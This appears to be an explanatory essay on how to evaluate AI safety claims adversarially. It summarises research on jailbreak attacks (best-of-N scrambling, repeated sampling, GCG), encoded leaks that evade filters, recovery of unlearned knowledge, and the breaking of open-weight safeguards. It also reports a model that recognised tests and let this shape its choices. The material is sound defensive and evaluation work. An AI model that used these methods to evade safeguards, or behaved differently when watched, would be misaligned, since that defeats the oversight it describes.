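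How Deep and colleagues counted leaks matters more than how many attacks they ran. Their scoring program, like the filter, looked for exact matches with the hidden text, so the filter blocked almost exactly the responses that the scorer would have counted as leaks. A response that spelled out a secret letter by letter, or in a simple code, would have passed the filter and scored zero. The attacker used the same score to decide which attempts to build on, so it was never rewarded for such encodings and would have dropped any that worked. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that encoded and reworded leaks escape both the filter and the scorer. The test was nominally adaptive, but the attacker optimized for the wrong goal, as in the failed attacks on Circuit Breakers.

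Code can reliably stop a known string from leaving a system word for word, however thoroughly an attacker has manipulated the model. It can't do the same for harmful advice, which has no fixed wording, and it acts too late if an agent has already sent an email or changed a file. Mia and colleagues found that a filter can make the final answer safe while the agent's plans, memory or use of tools remain compromised. Deep and colleagues work partly for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, but their simplest recommendation, keeping passwords from the model so that no prompt can extract them, requires no product.

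### Limiting what an agent can do

The same reasoning applies to actions. In a plan-then-execute design, the agent decides which steps to take before it reads any untrusted text. If a user asks it to send a colleague a summary of a report, it plans to open the report, summarize it and send the summary to that colleague. Instructions hidden in the report can't add a fourth step, because the agent has finished planning by the time it reads them.

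Nasr and colleagues left out three systems of this kind, CaMeL, IPIGuard and Tool Filter, because their attack would certainly have failed in most of the chosen cases. Five of the paper's fourteen authors had helped design CaMeL, which gave them some reason to favor it, but their argument rests on how the systems are designed, not on a failed search for attacks. If planted text can't influence the choice of actions, a stronger attack won't change that.

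These designs protect only the plan. The hidden instructions could still distort the summary unless something else prevents it. Many useful requests also can't be planned in advance. An agent told to deal with whatever a customer's email asks for has to read the email before it can plan its actions. Nasr and colleagues say that these designs suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce how much an agent can get done. They recommend testing them on tasks where the agent's next step depends partly on what it reads, since an attacker could influence that step.

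## Red-teaming the safety properties of large models

Few systems can rule out an attack by design, as those that follow a fixed plan can. More often, a developer claims that a model will not do something harmful, such as explain how to make a nerve agent, and supports the claim by red-teaming, in which people and programs try to make the model do it. The claim covers every possible prompt, so a failed attack proves as little here as it does for image models. Language models also sample their answers randomly, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next.

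### One answer per prompt

A model writes an answer by repeatedly computing a probability for every possible next token and drawing one. The temperature, which works as it did in defensive distillation, sets how random the draw is. At a temperature of 0 the model always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it draws from the probabilities unchanged. Many tests of attacks take a single answer per prompt, usually the most probable one.

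Suppose a model complies with a certain harmful request 0.5% of the time. A tester who asks once will almost certainly record a refusal, but someone who asks 500 times has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.995^500) of getting at least one harmful answer. The same p^N arithmetic applies to resubmitted images.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that needs almost no skill. A program randomly scrambles, capitalizes and changes some of the characters in a request, sends the result, and repeats this until the model complies. When 159 harmful requests were each sent once, unaltered, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with only one (0.6%). With 100 altered versions per request, the attack succeeded on 41% of them, and with 10,000 it succeeded on 78%. On GPT-4o, 100 versions cost $9 and were enough for half the requests. These models date from 2024, but Sonnet would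 have looked nearly perfect in a test that made each request only once. The same attack also succeeded on 52% of requests against the Circuit Breakers defense, without using gradients or any knowledge of the defense.

Hughes and colleagues tested how much two sources of randomness, the attacker's alterations to the prompt and the model's own sampling, contribute to an attack's success. With 500 tries on three leading models, altered prompts succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as repeating the unaltered request. When they kept the alterations but set the temperature to 0, the success rate after 10,000 tries fell by only 0.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus, but by 27.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. For most models, then, a developer would gain fairly little by making the answers deterministic.

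In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) combined repeated sampling with optimized prompts. They ran GCG for 250 steps on each of 100 harmful requests, then compared the success rate for one answer per prompt with the rate for 50.

| Model | One answer | 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
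| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover after starting a harmful answer | 4% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 2% | 11% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 on the usual test (first column) but does worse against a persistent attacker (second column), so anyone who compared the two by the usual test would have picked Gemma.

The last row shows that sampling more attempts only partly makes up for a poorly chosen attack, since attacks with a better objective or search had been far more successful against Circuit Breakers.

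One step of GCG takes as much computation as sampling 92 more answers, yet a standard run optimizes the prompt for hundreds of steps and then samples one answer. Beyer and colleagues raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points, without using more computation, by optimizing less and sampling more. They also found that only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently improved its prompts as it ran, so much of the success of the other attacks they tested may have come from the extra tries. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 46% of the requests when they simply asked each one 50 times, and to 65% when they asked 1,000 times. All four models they tested have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to larger ones.

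### Reading a curve of attempts

Some developers now publish system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, with attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Opus 4.5's results on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. A strong prompt injection succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred.

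If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance, ten would succeed 38% of the time and a hundred 99% of the time. The measured curve probably rises more slowly because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. The success rate after N independent attempts is

ASR(N) = average over i of [ 1 − (1 − p_i)^N ]

where p_i is the chance that one attempt at scenario i succeeds. Suppose that two models both have an average p_i of 1%. If the first has a 1% chance of failing in every scenario, 500 attempts break 99% of the scenarios. If the second always fails in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the others, 500 attempts break 1%. A test with one attempt per scenario can't tell these models apart.

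How the model is used matters as much as the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported no successful injections in 200 attempts when the model wrote code in a constrained environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Added safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

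A tester does not need a separate experiment for each N. If k of M stored answers to a request are harmful, the chance that N of them, picked at random, include at least one harmful answer is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N answers from M. With 2 harmful answers among 100, ten attempts succeed 19% of the time. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that this number describes an attacker's chances only if the attempts really differ. If the prompt never changes and neither the model nor the defense is random, a hundred attempts are just one attempt repeated.

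Testers would also like to extrapolate beyond the attempts they can afford. Hughes and colleagues found that success rates on many models roughly follow

−log( ASR(N) ) = a · N^(−b)

with a and b fitted for each model. Sonnet's rates of 41% and 78% correspond to a b of about 0.28, which would put the rate at 93% after a million tries. Using only the first 1,000 tries, they predicted the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 points, though their forecasts were consistently too low for the models that proved most vulnerable. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the data follow a clean power law. An average over requests with very different p_i can resemble one over a limited range, so a forecast far beyond the tested range is risky.

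If M independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/M, with 95% confidence. After 6,000 failures, that is 0.05% per attempt, and at this rate another 10,000 attempts would almost certainly include a success. The bound applies only to further attempts of the same kind. Willison (2026), a software developer, discussed a case in which 6,000 prompt injections failed. He wrote that training does seem to have made these attacks much harder, but that the failures don't guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach would also fail.

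### Errors by automated graders

An attack that makes 10,000 tries at each of 159 requests can produce up to 1.59 million answers, too many for people to read. Testers therefore use a program or a second language model to flag the harmful ones.

Repeated sampling magnifies such a grader's mistakes, as it does the model's. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. This hardly matters with one answer per request. With 100 answers per request, all of them harmless, there is a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, which would lead the tester to count the request as broken.

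*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an attack that sends each request several times without modifying it. The measured success rate was 100% using a check that looked only for refusal phrases, which counts incoherent answers as successes because they contain no refusal. The rate was 50% when a language model graded the content of the answers, and about 42% in an informal manual review. The same family of attacks ranked at the top or the bottom depending on the evaluation procedure. Even 42% is a serious failure rate for an attack that doesn't modify the request.

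A grader's false alarms can also hide real weaknesses. Hughes and colleagues stopped attacking a request once their grader flagged an answer, then read every flagged answer themselves. If they rejected the flag, they counted the request as safe, although more attempts might have succeeded. They attribute the apparent leveling off of success rates on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 to stopping early on false alarms.

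Graders also need a threshold that separates harmful answers from merely compliant ones. Beyer and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the scores fell into three groups. Refusals scored below 0.1, compliant but incomplete or irrelevant answers scored around 0.3 to 0.5, and harmful answers scored above 0.5. They set the threshold at 0.5. A threshold of 0.3 would have counted many useless answers as successes. Hughes and colleagues counted relevant information as a success even when it was incomplete, because an attacker might still exploit it. Both choices are defensible, but the resulting success rates are not comparable.

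Graders also miss harmful answers. Deep and colleagues' scoring program, for example, missed encoded leaks. Testers should therefore have people check samples of both flagged and unflagged answers, and publish the grader's error rates next to the attack's success rate.

### Knowledge that only seems to be gone

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model. Unlearning methods are supposed to remove it, so that no prompt can bring it back. Designers usually test this by asking the model questions on the removed subject. According to *K-Bench* (2026), methods that change the weights rely on the assumption that the answers to such questions are enough to show what a model still knows. But a model may answer incorrectly either because the knowledge is gone or because those questions no longer elicit it. Similarly, when a gradient attack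 fails, there may still be adversarial examples that the attack did not find.

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested two unlearning methods by rewording questions in simple ways or adding five worked examples before them. Accuracy on the supposedly removed material rose tenfold or more in some cases. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a score that can rise tenfold must start at 10% or lower, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Such a low score is hard to explain by ignorance alone and suggests that the model is failing to give its answer.

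In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested RMU, a leading unlearning method that disturbs the model's internal states on hazardous text. They trained the edited model on ten examples unrelated to the hazardous subject, and most of the lost abilities came back. Those examples couldn't have taught the model about weapons, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Removing certain directions from the model's internal states had a similar effect. Jailbreaks that earlier papers had reported as ineffective against unlearning also worked when the researchers applied them carefully.

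Retraining on the hazardous subject is a more natural attack, but its results are harder to interpret because the model might be learning the material afresh. To avoid this problem, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, divided the removed facts into two groups so that nobody could guess the second from the first. They then trained the model on the first group and tested it on the second. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. For example, a model that originally answered 60% of the questions correctly would now answer about 53% correctly.

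Researchers sometimes test unlearning by teaching a model new facts, making it forget them, and checking whether the facts return. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that this easier test overstates how well unlearning works on what a model learned in its original training, which is where dangerous knowledge usually comes from.

Some newer methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model runs, such as by corrupting the input or editing the model's internal states. *K-Bench* warns that these may suppress the visible output without changing the underlying knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes the more direct approach of filtering hazardous material out of the training data. A fact the model never saw cannot be recovered from it, though a user can still supply that fact in a prompt or through further training. A model trained on filtered data would also make a good control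 for tests of unlearning. If an edited model relearns the subject much faster than one that never saw it, the editing only hid the knowledge.

### Safeguards meant to survive tampering

When a developer publishes a model's weights, an attacker can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to make such retraining fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presents its method as the first to withstand the paper's rigorous red-teaming.

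The strength of a claim that safeguards withstand retraining depends on which attacks the designers considered. An attacker can vary the data, their order, and the size and number of training steps, among other things. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) found that such safeguards can fail when a tester changes only the random seed or small details of the training.

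Changing the seed takes the attacker no effort or insight. If one retraining run in five breaks a safeguard, a tester who tries three seeds has a 51% chance of never breaking it, while an attacker who tries ten has an 89% chance of breaking it at least once. The tester should therefore run many seeds and report the worst result and how often it occurred.

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) re-tested these defenses with a different type of attack. They note that the defenses were designed on the assumption that an attacker has to retrain a model to teach it harmful behavior. But a model already learned much harmful material in its original training, so the researchers tried well-known attacks that elicit it without retraining. Success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96% on three standard lists of harmful requests.

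Resistance to retraining is not enough for a developer who wants to publish the weights and say that the model is safe in anyone's hands, because an attacker who has the weights will choose whichever method is easiest. If the designer claimed only that the safeguard resists retraining, though, they could reasonably reply that a fair attack has to stay within that threat model.

### What a safety claim should state

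The rules of adaptive evaluation also apply to claims about what a model will not do, but "the model refuses to help with chemical weapons" is too vague to test. The table shows an invented version of this claim that is specific enough to refute.

| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat model | An outsider wants usable instructions for any weapon on a published list |
| Access | The public chat service with its filters on, without the weights |
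| Budget | $50,000 and six weeks |
| Attempts | 1,000 per weapon, spread over up to 20 accounts |
| Attacks | Designed for these filters, after the last change to them |
| Human testers | Twenty specialists who have a full description of the filters |
| Randomness | Every test repeated with the temperature at 0 and all seeds fixed |
| Refuting result | Usable instructions for even one weapon, as judged by two chemists |

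Without the row on attacks, a developer could test a safeguard only on the attack that prompted it. Anthropic re-released its model Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 with a new classifier, a separate model that screens for dangerous uses. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that in over 99% of cases the classifier blocked the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. The repair is useful, but this figure measures performance against one known technique, and the next attacker will use a variant.

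Human testers need the description because designs leak, and Nasr and colleagues had more success against MELON once their search had one.

Fixing the randomness lets testers reproduce each failure exactly and, as with the image defenses, check whether noise was hindering their attack. This supplements tests with the randomness left on, since the real system remains random and an attacker can keep sampling from it.

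### Laboratory reports and outside audits

Published reports vary widely in how well they meet these requirements. VentureBeat also compared what four developers disclosed about prompt injection by mid-2026. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 covered tool use, coding, computer use and web browsing. It gave attack success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and after 1 and 200 attempts in some other tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score against known attacks, and only for connections to outside services. Google published no prompt injection figures for Gemini 3, and Meta relied on AgentDojo. Scores against known attacks can be very misleading, as AgentDojo's standard template showed.

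Developers of open-weight models have disclosed less about the risks specific to these models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that these developers were thoroughly testing what their models can do after someone removes the safeguards.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more specific about what was tested. The two are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users. Each section states which version was evaluated. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, and outside evaluators examined versions with and without harmlessness training, which helps separate the model's abilities from the effect of that training. The card also includes unwelcome results. For example, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did.

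According to the card's summary, Anthropic has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. This wording accurately reports that testers searched and found none. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard they searched and what counts as critical, so readers also need the number of attempts, the testers' knowledge and the severity scale.

A claim also needs a result that would count against it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the next card, from November. He agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the company's second threshold for biological risk, but asked what higher numbers would have triggered it. If the developer decides this only after seeing the results, an outsider can't check the decision.

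Tests may also mislead evaluators if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic used a grader with access to Mythos 5.2's internal activity to score transcripts from an automated audit. In 43% of them, the score indicated that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the model's card gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Comparing behavior on the same tasks with and without the signs of a test would help to estimate both.

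Outside auditors could ask for this kind of evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under dates set on December 3, each company has until the end of the year to form an internal team that monitors the safety of its models and to hire an external auditor to do the same, with no penalty for missing the deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

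These terms specify who will check the models and by when. They would allow an auditor to review paperwork, rerun the company's own benchmarks, or hire attackers and give them a full description of the safeguards. Only the last option would come close to an adaptive evaluation. The January standards could require that option by setting the auditors' access, budget and number of attempts. The White House is also considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

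### Cost, definitions and limits on attempts

Parts of worst-case testing are easy to repeat for every release, though developers could object that the whole process costs too much. Sampling more answers takes little computation compared with optimizing prompts, and evaluators can use one stored set of answers to calculate the success rate for every smaller number of attempts. Designing attacks for a particular safeguard takes more effort, and AI agents can do it only some of the time. A developer could reserve this effort for the few claims where one failure would be serious, and say which other claims rest on ordinary benchmarks.

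Harmful output is hard to define. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando et al., 2025) argues that research on attacks and defenses has moved to problems that are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than small changes to images, where progress was already slow. A program can check that a change to an image is within the allowed limit and that the resulting label is wrong, but it can't judge as reliably whether a page of chemistry would help someone build a weapon.

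Anthropic faced this problem soon after it launched Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model and that the company denied it was a real jailbreak. When the model returned to service, Anthropic published a list of the harms its cybersecurity classifiers are and are not designed to prevent, along with a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Applying such lists still takes judgment, but publishing them before attacks begin makes it harder for either side to redefine success afterward.

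Rando and colleagues' objection applies most strongly to harmful advice. Testers of prompt injection can choose a concrete event, such as an agent sending a certain file to a stranger, and testers of unlearning can ask about specific facts. These narrower goals leave out some real harms, but different teams can measure success in the same way and compare results over time.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can limit attempts and ban accounts. At a success rate of 0.5% per try, an attacker who loses the account after ten tries succeeds only 4.9% of the time. If the attacker can open 50 accounts, the total rises to 500 tries and the chance of success to 92%. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 also required users to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, which may help the company spot repeated attempts. These measures belong in the threat model,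 and testers should attack them like any other safeguard.

Account bans do nothing once the weights are public, because the attacker can run the model on their own computer. They also do little against prompt injection, where the attacker needs no account and the accounts involved belong to the victims. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page gets a new attempt whenever someone's agent reads it. The company can still block the page once it notices the attack, so a realistic limit on attempts would be the number of agents that read the page before then.
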